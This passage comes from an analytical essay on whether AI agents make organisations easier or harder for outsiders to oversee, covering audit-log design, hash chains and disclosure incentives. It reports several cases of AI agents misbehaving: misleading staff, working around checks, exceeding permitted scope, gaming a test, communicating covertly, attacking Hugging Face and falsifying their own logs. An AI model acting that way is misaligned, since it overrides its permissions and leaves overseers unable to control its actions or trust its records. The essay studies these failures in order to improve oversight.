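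The insurer's agents might also leave something out by mistake. If the same model handles claims and summarizes them, it may make the same error twice. It could misclassify a burst pipe as gradual damage, refuse the claim, and then count the refusal as correct in the report to the board. The board might be entitled to rely on that report. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that directors may trust their subordinates, "whether human or algorithmic", as long as they have good-faith reasons for confidence.

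An agent can give a false account of itself even when nobody wants it to. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Claude misled company personnel and at one point suggested that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as CEO, performance in its offices improved substantially, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal. These models are now old, and selling drinks is very different from reporting to a regulator, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often an agent would mislead an overseer today.

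The wider argument is still mostly a prediction, although companies' control over what outsiders read is well established. It concerns the second and third questions, which are what overseers can obtain and whether they can interpret it. Overseers who can open the original transcripts can compare them with the summary, but they don't always have the right to see them. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate after a serious incident, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specifically require the provider to report its findings.

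Outsiders may also use AI systems to read the company's reports. Hadshar expects the amount of information to grow so quickly that people will have to use AI to decide what deserves attention. The builders of those systems would then have some influence over what a journalist or a judge notices.

### Everyone did their part

Suppose the regulator finds that the insurer wrongly refused the claim for the ceiling. One company trained the model, another turned it into a claims agent, and a third supplied local repair prices that were a year out of date. The insurer's staff wrote a strict instruction about gradual damage, and a manager approved it after seeing good results on a few hundred test claims. Each of these companies and employees can show that they did roughly what they had agreed to do.

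Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge belong to different parties and none of them has a complete view of the risk. The AI Act divides obligations between companies that provide models, build systems and deploy them. Companies later in this chain are supposed to manage risks using information from earlier ones, but that information may be too vague or arrive too late. The companies that supply an agent's tools often fall outside all of these categories, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to make them share information.

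The rules on human oversight have a similar gap. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, but may leave some oversight measures to the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act does not clearly require the deployer to carry out those measures. The EU has also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

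This argument rests on a close reading of one law and concerns whether an overseer can act against someone. An insurance regulator is in a stronger position than the argument might suggest, because it can hold the licensed insurer responsible for the refusal, fine it and leave it to recover the money from its suppliers. Finding out which part needs fixing is harder. If the regulator blames the instruction when the old price data caused the error, the insurer will pay its fine and go on refusing similar claims.

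### The cost of keeping people involved

The insurer could avoid some of these problems by having people review more of the agents' work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage this, because a company that maintains strict human oversight may fall behind rivals that give AI systems more authority, and could eventually become uncompetitive. They also expect companies and individuals to invest less in skills that AI seems likely to replace. Fewer people would then be able to review the agents' work, even at companies that wanted human reviewers.

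*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* goes further and describes the erosion of human oversight as "just a matter of time". It argues that boards remain essential only as long as people are at least competitive at certain tasks, including monitoring. That may be right if monitoring is only meant to catch errors. But shareholders and courts also want a person who must answer for a decision, and an AI system that catches more errors does not give them one.

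Competition would matter less if rules required every insurer to keep the same human checks, because none would gain by dropping them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt such rules would hold, because they expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence regulation and public opinion.

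## The view that design and access rights decide the matter

The auditor in the optimists' example has every claim file, the exact version of the agent and the right to rerun it, while the regulator in the pessimists' example gets a summary written by the company's own agents. Both could be looking at the same insurer running the same software. This suggests a third view, that automation's effect on oversight depends on what somebody chose to record, who holds the record and who may open it.

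Several parties make these choices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging and the companies that deploy agents responsible for configuring it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep the audit trail coherent. So the company that built the claims agent decides whether the system can record plans the agent considered and dropped, and the insurer decides whether to turn that feature on. The document also says that "authorised parties" should be able to verify the record, so someone has to decide whether a regulator or a claimant is one of them.

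Supporters of this view can accept that more recording isn't always better. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that lasting records can sustain cooperation, because future trading partners can see and punish bad behavior. But in some economic models erasing records helps, for example by preventing everyone from flocking to a few agents with long, favorable histories.

### Five properties of an auditable system

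*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out what a good design would contain, starting from what an auditor must establish: which action she is judging, what happened around it, whether it broke a stated rule, who was responsible, and how far she can trust the record. Each requires a different property of the system.

*Action recoverability* means the auditor can reconstruct the actions that matter. Suppose the log records that the agent looked up repair prices for the ruined ceiling, but not the search terms or the price it found. The auditor knows the search happened, but can't tell whether the agent looked up the right material in the right city.

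*Lifecycle coverage* means that the record includes the steps around an action, such as failed attempts, retries and approvals. The agent might first have written a letter blaming the claimant for poor maintenance, then cited gradual damage instead after an automatic check blocked that letter for lack of evidence. If the insurer keeps only the final letter, the agent's way around the check looks like an ordinary refusal.

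*Policy checkability* means that an auditor can tell from the record whether the agent followed a rule. Suppose the insurer requires a manager to approve any refusal of a claim above £5,000 before the letter goes out. If the log doesn't include the time of approval, the auditor can't tell whether the approval came before the letter, and she should report that the question is undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that if none of the relevant steps records a detail that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the system followed that rule, however many other events the log contains.

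*Responsibility attribution* means the auditor can trace an action back to whoever started it. The fraud-checking agent might send the ceiling photographs to an outside image-analysis service, which reports old staining. If the log lists only the service, the auditor doesn't know which agent asked for the analysis, on whose instructions, or who chose that service.

*Evidence integrity* means the record is protected against undetected changes. If the reasons for refusals are stored in an ordinary database, an employee could rewrite them after the regulator's first letter arrives. Nian and colleagues treat this property as the foundation of the other four and grade it from no protection to digitally signed entries.

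They also show that some of this is practical. Their tool for checking an agent's actions in advance and writing signed records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than the seconds a model may take to respond. But they tested their own tools, on open-source systems, and have not yet done a complete audit covering all five properties. Their framework also handles only rules that a machine can check, such as "a manager approved this first." It can't handle "refuse only claims that the policy really excludes," which matters more to the claimant.

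### Authentic records that leave the legal question open

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers what a court or regulator can conclude from a record that nobody has altered. The argument covers yes-or-no findings about particular events. To support one, a record has to connect the events to the relevant legal category, such as "protected data". It also has to contain the relation that the finding depends on, such as whether one piece of information came from another. Janssen gives four kinds of finding, which at the insurer might look like this:

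| Finding | What a plain log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Could a person have stopped the refusal? | The draft reached a manager's queue at 09:14 and the letter left at 09:16 | Whether she had the authority and a realistic chance to stop it |
| Did protected data leave the company? | An agent sent a file to a repair firm | Whether the file contained protected data and the firm counted as outside |
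| Did confidential information stay where it belonged? | One agent read a medical file and another set a home-insurance premium | Whether the premium drew on the medical file |
| Did the agent have authority to pay? | The agent paid £8,000 | Whether its permission covered that amount and was still in force |

The first row concerns human oversight. The log can record both times accurately even if the manager was at lunch, or could read the queue but not stop a letter. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties. Janssen argues that a plain log may satisfy part of the logging duty without showing that effective oversight was possible.

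Adding a record of the manager's approval doesn't necessarily solve this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email. The firm's rule requires an approval on a separate authorization server, naming the recipient and the attachment. Its agent sends a document to a press address after someone confirms the message in a chat window, but the server has no approval for it. The agent's log shows the confirmation, even though the email broke the rule. Even a valid approval would not show what the person understood when giving it.

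Janssen presents the two requirements as necessary but not sufficient, since someone could still fill in the categories falsely. Janssen predicts that adding more logs without meeting them will help overseers less and less, and proposes to test the argument by giving three groups of experts different versions of the same records, but has not yet run the experiment. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which discusses American lenders' duty to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, offers some support from practice. In one working deployment in regulated finance, none of the agent frameworks could produce a suitable record of each decision without extra infrastructure, although most of the frameworks' logs were adequate for debugging.

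Even a record that supports the right finding is not enough unless someone has the power to act on it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe a log as evidence and say accountability also requires a forum that can question the organization and demand a correction. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed traces of what agents did, but only two clearly showed a way to reverse or repair an action, and only one a way for affected people to challenge it. Companies may have such arrangements without publishing them, and the sample wasn't representative. Still, the documents suggest that builders have given more thought to recording agents' actions than to helping affected people contest them.

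### Why a firm might keep a thinner record

Nian and colleagues recommend "selective recording" as one way to reduce costs and protect privacy. But the insurer would choose what to record, and a court might later use those records against it.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) argue that consumers are better off when a firm has to disclose the risks it already knows about, but that a firm has more reason to look for risks if it may stay silent about bad results. By the same reasoning, an insurer that tests its agents every month for unfair treatment might stop if it had to send every result to the regulator.

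Suppose detailed records cost the insurer £100,000 a year and save it £300,000 by exposing mistakes. Each year, its agents have a one-in-five chance of wrongly refusing a whole class of claims, which carries a £20 million penalty. The regulator would prove this 5 percent of the time without the records and 15 percent with them. The expected penalty is £200,000 a year without the records (0.2 × 0.05 × £20 million) and £600,000 with them. The records therefore leave the insurer £200,000 a year worse off, even though they improve its work.

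Doubling the penalty for everyone would make this worse, because the records would then leave the insurer £600,000 worse off. Hamdani and Klement likewise argue that harsh penalties on professional firms might discourage them from monitoring for misconduct. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, favor high penalties with reductions for firms that monitor, investigate and report. They would set the reduced penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection, which would be £20 million for a harm of £3 million that the regulator detects 15 percent of the time. In the example, if an insurer with good records still faces a £20 million penalty, the penalty for one without them must exceed £40 million to make keeping records financially worthwhile.

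The incentive to stay ignorant depends on the liability rule. Polinsky and Shavell find that this incentive disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. That result may not apply to claims handling. A claimant who never learns that her claim was wrongly refused won't sue, so a record that reveals the mistake can still cost the insurer money.

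Firms also want records for their own purposes. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in governing AI, and 76.1 percent rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. An executive may also want an audit trail without wanting a regulator to read it.

The law can also make inadequate records count against a firm by putting the burden of proof on it. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulates a Hong Kong asset manager that must be able to show that each person it sends marketing to has consented. If its records conflict, the simulation counts the contact as a breach. If the insurer had to prove that a manager approved each large refusal in time, it would probably start logging the missing timestamp.

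### Volkswagen's software as deception and as evidence

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that kept emissions within legal limits during official tests but let them exceed the limits in normal driving. Inspectors could measure a car's emissions correctly in the laboratory and still be wrong about its emissions on the road. Once the software was installed, it misled inspectors at every test without anyone having to lie to them.

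The software later became evidence. *How they did it* (2017), a study by American and German researchers, analyzed about 900 versions of engine software and found possible cheating code in more than 400 of them, covering eight years. It also reported strong evidence that the supplier Bosch created the code and that Volkswagen and Fiat then enabled it for their own vehicles. A laboratory emissions test could not have shown who created the code and who enabled it.

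There were probably other records to find. In The Truth About Cars' *This Is How Volkswagen's Diesel Emissions Cheat Works, According to ECU Hacker* (2015), a former BMW engineer explains that carmakers carefully document changes to engine software for legal reasons. Rules can therefore lead firms to create records they may later regret.

The researchers could examine the code itself, so they learned from software that had misled other outsiders. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that laboratory testing was "just not enough anymore". But this evidence came after years of excess pollution. Volkswagen also could not quietly destroy every copy of its software, because it was inside cars that customers had already bought. The insurer's auditor lacks that advantage, because the insurer's agents run on servers that the insurer or its suppliers control. If those companies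 delete the version that handled claims in March, there may be no other copy.

### What the view predicts

People can use the third view to explain any outcome, blaming the design of the records when oversight fails and praising it when oversight succeeds. Used this way, the view only restates the question. To predict anything, its supporters have to claim that changing the records, or who can see them, would greatly change how much outsiders find out even if the automation stayed the same.

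Voroshilov's simulation allows one such comparison. A manager repeatedly pressed an agent to contact more clients, although its written instructions limited whom it could email. The agent searched for people outside the permitted group in all 15 runs but emailed any of them in only four. An overseer with only the sent emails would therefore notice a problem in four runs, while one with the search history would notice it in all 15. When Voroshilov left the limits out of the instructions, the agent emailed people outside the group in 13 of 15 runs. This was a small simulation of a fictional firm, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, but the comparison between the two overseers doesn't depend on them.

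*Hearsay* (2026) tests whether it matters who writes the record. People and AI models read records of agents' runs written by the software that runs the agents. The best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. A separate record made it possible to check what the first had left out or added. The prediction holds here too, but the paper also gives pessimists some support, because in all 16 agent frameworks the researchers audited, the software running the agent was the only writer of the record.

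A larger test from outside AI is harder to interpret. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?*, studied what happened when China automated its air-pollution monitoring because it suspected local tampering. Using 654 comparisons around the dates when cities switched over, they found that reported levels of PM10, a type of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. Optimists can attribute the rise to automation itself, while supporters of the third view can reply that the change mattered because it made the figures harder for local officials to alter. Evidence from automatic monitors whose readings those officials could still edit would help separate the two explanations.

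The third view becomes the same as the optimists' view if good records become the normal result of automation. For that to happen, firms would have to benefit from keeping them or be legally required to, and outsiders would need the right to open them and the ability to understand them. It becomes the pessimists' view if no design that firms would adopt can give overseers what they need. For instance, firms might always prefer thin records, or the real reason for a refusal might remain inside the model, where no log can capture it. Overseers might also be unable to read even excellent records in time to act on them.

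If neither set of conditions holds, one of two insurers using the same agents could be much harder to oversee than the other. A regulator should then be able to predict which one from their logging settings and supplier contracts, before either has refused a claim.

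## Are the records complete, and can they be trusted?

Supporters of the three views disagree about how much of the agents' work is recorded. No published study seems to have settled this by comparing what a company's agents did with what was logged. The evidence comes from surveys of security staff, a government audit, and long experience with human records and older computer systems.

### What security staff report

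Two figures often come up in arguments about agents: 38 percent of organizations monitor AI traffic from end to end, and 17 percent monitor what agents send one another. Both probably come from a survey by Akto, although Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, credit them to a March 2026 survey by the accounting firm EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group behind a security standard for agents. Vineet, an Akto employee, reports the same two numbers from Akto's survey in *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025*, in nearly the same words. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported Akto's 38 percent in December 2025, before the March 2026 survey.

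Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) describes its respondents as more than 100 security leaders and architects. Even with a random sample of 100, the 38 percent could be off by nine or ten points in either direction. Akto also sells software for monitoring agents, so it benefits if companies think they monitor too little.

Vineet writes about monitoring "AI traffic", meaning prompts, tool calls and outputs, while Digital Commerce 360 writes about monitoring "agent decisions". Monitoring is also different from keeping records, which an overseer who arrives next year would need. A company can save every tool call without anyone looking at it, or watch a live display and delete the data an hour later. The share of companies with full records could therefore be higher or lower than 38 percent.

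A survey about unapproved agents has the same kind of problem. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write that 82 percent of organizations found agents running that nobody had approved, a figure from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). They warn that the figure is rough because the survey was for a vendor of control tools. The survey drew responses from 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance press release, 2026). Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for it and helped write the questions.

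The 82 percent had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. Another department may well have approved the agent, and the security staff knew about it by the time they answered. Still, 68 percent of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of respondents were confident despite having found an unknown agent within the year. Some may have been confident because they had just bought the tool that found the agent.

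Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation or scripting (51 percent), and 40 percent found them in software subscriptions with built-in automation. At the invented insurer, an employee might set up an assistant in a spreadsheet program to draft refusal letters. The claims system's log would show only that the employee sent a letter. If the regulator asked for every agent transcript, the insurer could in good faith hand over all the transcripts it knew about and still omit this agent's.

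Other surveys suggest that few companies could provide a full list of their agents. Akto found that 21 percent had a complete, up-to-date inventory, and WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) found that 18 percent had formally inventoried all of theirs. Schwake's *The Era of Agentic Security is Here* (2026) reports that 48.9 percent of organizations cannot see traffic between machines or monitor their agents. WitnessAI and Schwake's employer, Salt Security, also sell security products. But the respondents were admitting to weaknesses in their own work, which people don't usually exaggerate unless they want a bigger budget. Even if twice as many companies had a complete inventory as Akto found, most still couldn't give a regulator a full list.

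Practice also differs between companies, as expected under the third view. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 24 percent of respondents said an action beyond an agent's permitted scope must be logged, 38 percent said a person must approve it, and 11 percent said the system blocks it automatically.

### A federal list with gaps

US federal agencies must compile inventories of how they use AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress and has no product to sell, relied on documents rather than opinions. In December 2023 it reported that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given comprehensive information about each use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite this finding as a sign that even government agencies can't reliably list their own AI.

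The audit took place when these inventories were new and covered all kinds of AI, so it is weak evidence about how agencies record the work of AI agents today. It does show that a legal duty to keep an inventory doesn't guarantee a good one. Checking the entries for missing details can't reveal uses that an agency never listed.

### Bankers on WhatsApp

Human organizations also leave a lot out of their records, even when the law requires the records to be complete. American brokerage firms must preserve their business communications so that regulators can inspect them. In December 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because it had not kept the business messages that employees had been sending for years by text, WhatsApp and personal email. Some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing the rule had broken it themselves. The firm had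 also answered the commission's requests for documents in other investigations without searching these employees' phones, so investigators had been working with incomplete evidence.

The practice was widespread. In September 2022 the commission announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms, and by early 2025 its total penalties for such cases had passed $2 billion. It learned how common the problem was partly because the firms collected messages from the personal phones of a sample of their staff.

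This is a low baseline for judging agents' records. These offices were among the most closely regulated in the world, and most businesses have no comparable duty to save employees' messages to each other. An agent has no personal phone, and everything it sends passes through systems that can keep a copy. So if the insurer turns logging on, it should have a better record of its agents' messages than JPMorgan had of its bankers'.

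But the people who run the agents can still send messages by phone, and employees can use AI tools their employer doesn't control. In a March 2026 survey by EY (2026), 45 percent of technology executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year because employees had used unauthorized AI tools. Work done in those tools may leave no record the employer can search, much like the bankers' WhatsApp messages.

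A precise comparison isn't possible because the penalties don't show what share of the bankers' messages was missing, and the surveys don't measure what share of agents' actions goes unrecorded.

### Horizon

Detailed, orderly records can also be wrong. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of those branches, generally had to make up any shortfall it showed. When they said they had taken nothing, the Post Office usually trusted Horizon's figures. More than 900 people, about 700 of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself, were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data, and some went to prison.

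A fault in Horizon could create a debt. In 2015 a subpostmaster serving Dalmellington, in Scotland, tried to record £8,000 in cash arriving at an outlying branch. The screen didn't clear, so the subpostmaster kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the cash four times. The branch had £8,000 but its accounts showed £32,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short, although no money was missing.

Such errors were hard to challenge in court because English law presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and a subpostmaster had little chance of finding any. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office resisted disclosing it even when 555 subpostmasters sued together. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". It also found that Fujitsu staff could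 change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

Horizon was accounting software with no AI in it, and managers and lawyers did much of the harm by ignoring warnings. The case is still strong evidence against assuming that more computer records will leave outsiders better informed, because Horizon's records led prosecutors and juries to disbelieve people who were telling the truth.

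The case also shows what overseers might lose when agents replace employees. The subpostmasters were present when the errors happened, knew that the figures were wrong, and had strong reasons to keep saying so. An agent that recorded £8,000 four times might never report the error. At the insurer, the claimant would still object to a refusal, but if the log wrongly showed that she had never sent a plumber's invoice, she would need her own copy of the email to prove that she had.

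### Three linked entries

A tamper-evident log would have dealt with part of the problem at the Post Office, because outsiders could have detected changes to old entries. Nian and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. In an append-only log, nobody can delete or reorder entries. The next level links the entries using hashes, and the highest adds digital signatures. Nian and colleagues also surveyed existing approaches to agent records and found only two with tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

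A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same hash. Real hashes are often 64 characters long, but the invented ones below have four.

| Entry | What the log records | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
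|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, opened the policy | 0000 | 7c1a |
| 2 | 09:15, checked photographs, no old staining | 7c1a | e90b |
| 3 | 09:16, sent refusal letter | e90b | 42d7 |

The software calculates the hash of entry 2 from that entry's text and 7c1a, the hash of entry 1. It then copies the result, e90b, into entry 3 before hashing that entry. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

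Suppose the regulator asks about this claim, and an employee changes "no old staining" to "old staining" in entry 2 to make the refusal look justified. The hash of entry 2 is now 5f38, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, e90b. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

A more careful employee would also put 5f38 into entry 3 and recalculate its hash, which becomes b06d. The hashes in all three entries would then match again. To catch this, the auditor needs a copy of the original final hash, 42d7, kept somewhere the insurer can't change it. The insurer could send the latest hash to the regulator every night. The regulator would store only one short code a day and receive no customer data, but it could later use that code to check the whole log up to that night. The same copy would expose an employee who deleted entry 3, since the two remaining entries would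 otherwise look like a complete log.

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key approved a log entry. Outsiders can check the signature without relying on the insurer's systems. But if the insurer holds the key, it can rewrite the log and sign the new version, so signatures work best alongside a copy of the log held elsewhere.

### What the links cannot show

The method protects an entry only after the software has written it, so if the agent misread the photographs and recorded old staining that wasn't there, the log will preserve the mistake. Horizon's four entries of £8,000 would also have passed every check described above.

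It also can't show that the log is complete. If the software never records that the agent opened the claimant's medical file, entries 1, 2 and 3 will still link without a gap. Nian and colleagues point out that when a whole stage of a run, such as approval, is missing from the log, an auditor can't tell whether it never happened or nobody recorded it. They suggest that markers at the beginning and end of each stage might help. A log with a start marker for an approval and no end marker would at least show that something was missing. But software that leaves out a whole stage can leave out both markers.

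These gaps are another reason to care who writes the record. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the system watching an agent should write it, "never the agent itself". They cite a United Nations scientific panel's account of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The panel reported that agents under evaluation had falsified their own activity logs. Separate software is safer only if the agent can't interfere with it. Nian and colleagues counted 617 security findings in six prominent open-source agent projects, and a serious flaw could let an attacker or an agent send false events to an otherwise sound log.

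An older way to look for missing entries is to compare the company's records with somebody else's. The insurer's bank has records of the claims paid, and the company that supplies the model has records of the requests it billed for. If the supplier billed for 8.4 million requests and the insurer's logs contain 8 million, the auditor should ask what the other 400,000 were for. Refusals are harder to check because no money moves, but the auditor can ask a sample of claimants for copies of their refusal letters. Similarly, in the securities regulator's cases, the messages missing from the firms' archives were still on employees' phones.

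Auditors can sometimes also recover part of what wasn't logged. In controlled experiments, Nian and colleagues recovered some information about who was responsible for an action when the usual logs were missing. That might be enough to direct an investigation, though a court may want more evidence before it holds anyone responsible.

### Audits and the incentive to hide

Checks like these cost less when software does most of the work, so overseers could make them more often. The economists Gans and Holden model how companies would respond to this in an October 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In their model, more frequent audits deter some violations, but the remaining ones are better concealed.

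A simpler example, with invented numbers and its own assumptions, shows how both effects can happen together. Suppose 100 insurers could each profit from an unlawful rule that refuses valid claims. The rule would earn 80 of them £50,000 a year, another ten £250,000, and the last ten £500,000. An insurer caught using the rule is fined £1 million. Each audit has a 20 percent chance of finding the rule if the insurer hasn't hidden it. Hiding it costs £250,000 and cuts that chance to 2 percent. Each insurer knows these numbers and chooses whatever it expects to be most profitable, and the audits are independent of one another.

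| | One audit a year | Four audits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an open violation | 20% | 59% |
| Chance of finding a hidden violation | 2% | 7.8% |
| Expected cost of an open violation | £200,000 | £590,000 |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation, including the hiding | £270,000 | £328,000 |
| Insurers that break the law | 20, all openly | 10, all hidden |
| Insurers caught, on average | 4 | 0.8 |

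The extra audits halve the number of insurers breaking the law but cut the number caught by four-fifths. A regulator that looked only at its caseload would think the problem had nearly disappeared. The audits are still useful, because the share of insurers with a clean result that are breaking the law falls from about 17 percent with one audit a year to about 9 percent with four.

The assumption that each audit is an independent attempt overstates the regulator's chance of detecting a problem. An insurer that found a way past the auditor's method in January can probably use it again in April, so four audits may be little better than one. Changing the method or the sample of claims could help more than adding another audit.

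The cost of hiding a violation matters even more. If hiding a rule means rewriting old log entries, sending the regulator a hash of the log every night makes the rule much harder to hide. Suppose the nightly hash raises the cost of hiding from £250,000 to £450,000. With four audits a year, a hidden violation would then have an expected cost of £528,000, and the last ten insurers would obey the law too.

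But an insurer that can keep the rule out of the log doesn't need to rewrite any entries. It might do this by running the rule through an agent that isn't on any inventory, which would cost perhaps £50,000. In that case, 20 insurers would break the law and hide it whether the regulator audited once a year or four times, though the three extra audits would catch about one more of them.

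## Can outsiders make sense of the records?

An overseer who has obtained a complete and honest record still has to understand it. Optimists expect AI to do most of the reading, while pessimists expect that there will be too much material, and that it will be too strange, for people to understand even with AI's help. The most detailed evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out how its agents had come to break into another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Both organizations study the risks of AI.

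### The break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

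Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that an internal service for installing software also let them leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used the service this way. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, running their own commands on its servers and copying private data.

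OpenAI and the outside researchers published separate reports on August 26 that differ on the motive for the attack. OpenAI presents it mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. The agents mostly wanted information from Hugging Face about the scoring software, so that they could make those answers look honestly earned. They had also misjudged the scoring, since OpenAI's version never checked how an agent got its answer.

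According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), press accounts had commonly assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers. Someone with only Hugging Face's server logs could reasonably have thought the same. People with the agents' transcripts could find another explanation, but only if they had time to piece it together.

### Staff who had the records first

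OpenAI's own employees could open all these records weeks before any outsider did. The dates below come from OpenAI.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using an improvised message board, and decide that they don't need to stop the run |
| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by agents crashes the software service. Staff find signs of a serious compromise and take the service offline |
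| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume, using a rebuilt service |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affects OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Another alert goes off at OpenAI, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Staff find evidence connecting their agents to the break-in, tell Hugging Face and begin containment |
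| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The staff who responded on June 27 correctly identified the message board, 24 days before the public heard of it. An internal team had seen agents using the board and reaching the internet about a month before that, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not understand the significance of the communication between agents.

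These people knew the systems, could open any file and could ask the colleague at the next desk. Part of the failure was that somebody had looked at the right facts and judged them unimportant. An insurance regulator with the same access to an insurer's agents could easily make the same mistake.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but a weak test, because OpenAI had by then refined its reviews of such reasoning with this incident in mind. The next group of agents may do something nobody has thought to look for.

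### Three visits

The outside researchers had planned a single visit, from the evening of July 29 to July 31. OpenAI invited them back twice, and each time their understanding changed noticeably.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message board | State of the inquiry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
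| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | All 1.2 million entries | Better grasp of the agents' reasoning, but most of their activity still missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | All 1.2 million entries | Nearly complete transcripts and a detailed chronology |

Agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them, so most of the 1.2 million entries made no sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues had to write rules for recognizing the pieces and fitting them back together, which gave them about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They could not classify some entries.

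The researchers also had to work out when each action happened. Each transcript came with only rough start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions in the time available. The researchers used moments when an agent saw the time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid some known times and estimated them. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates fell within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the trials are weaker evidence of accuracy in long stretches without one.

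That is accurate enough for a chronology of several days. It would not show whether a manager at the invented insurer approved a refusal before the letter went out if the two events were only two minutes apart. Nearly all of this effort would have been unnecessary if the software had recorded the time of every action, as supporters of the third view would point out.

The agents' language was also hard to understand. They wrote to each other in strings of capital letters and abbreviations, and named themselves after their tasks. Until the third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to one of the main coordinators. No handbook existed for the researchers to check. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but largely to learn how OpenAI had assembled the data and what its staff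 thought of the agents' behavior.

### Testing what was missing

The researchers had 285 transcripts but didn't know whether these covered most of what had happened or only a small part. Every message on the board should correspond to an action in some agent's transcript, so to find out, they picked messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one.

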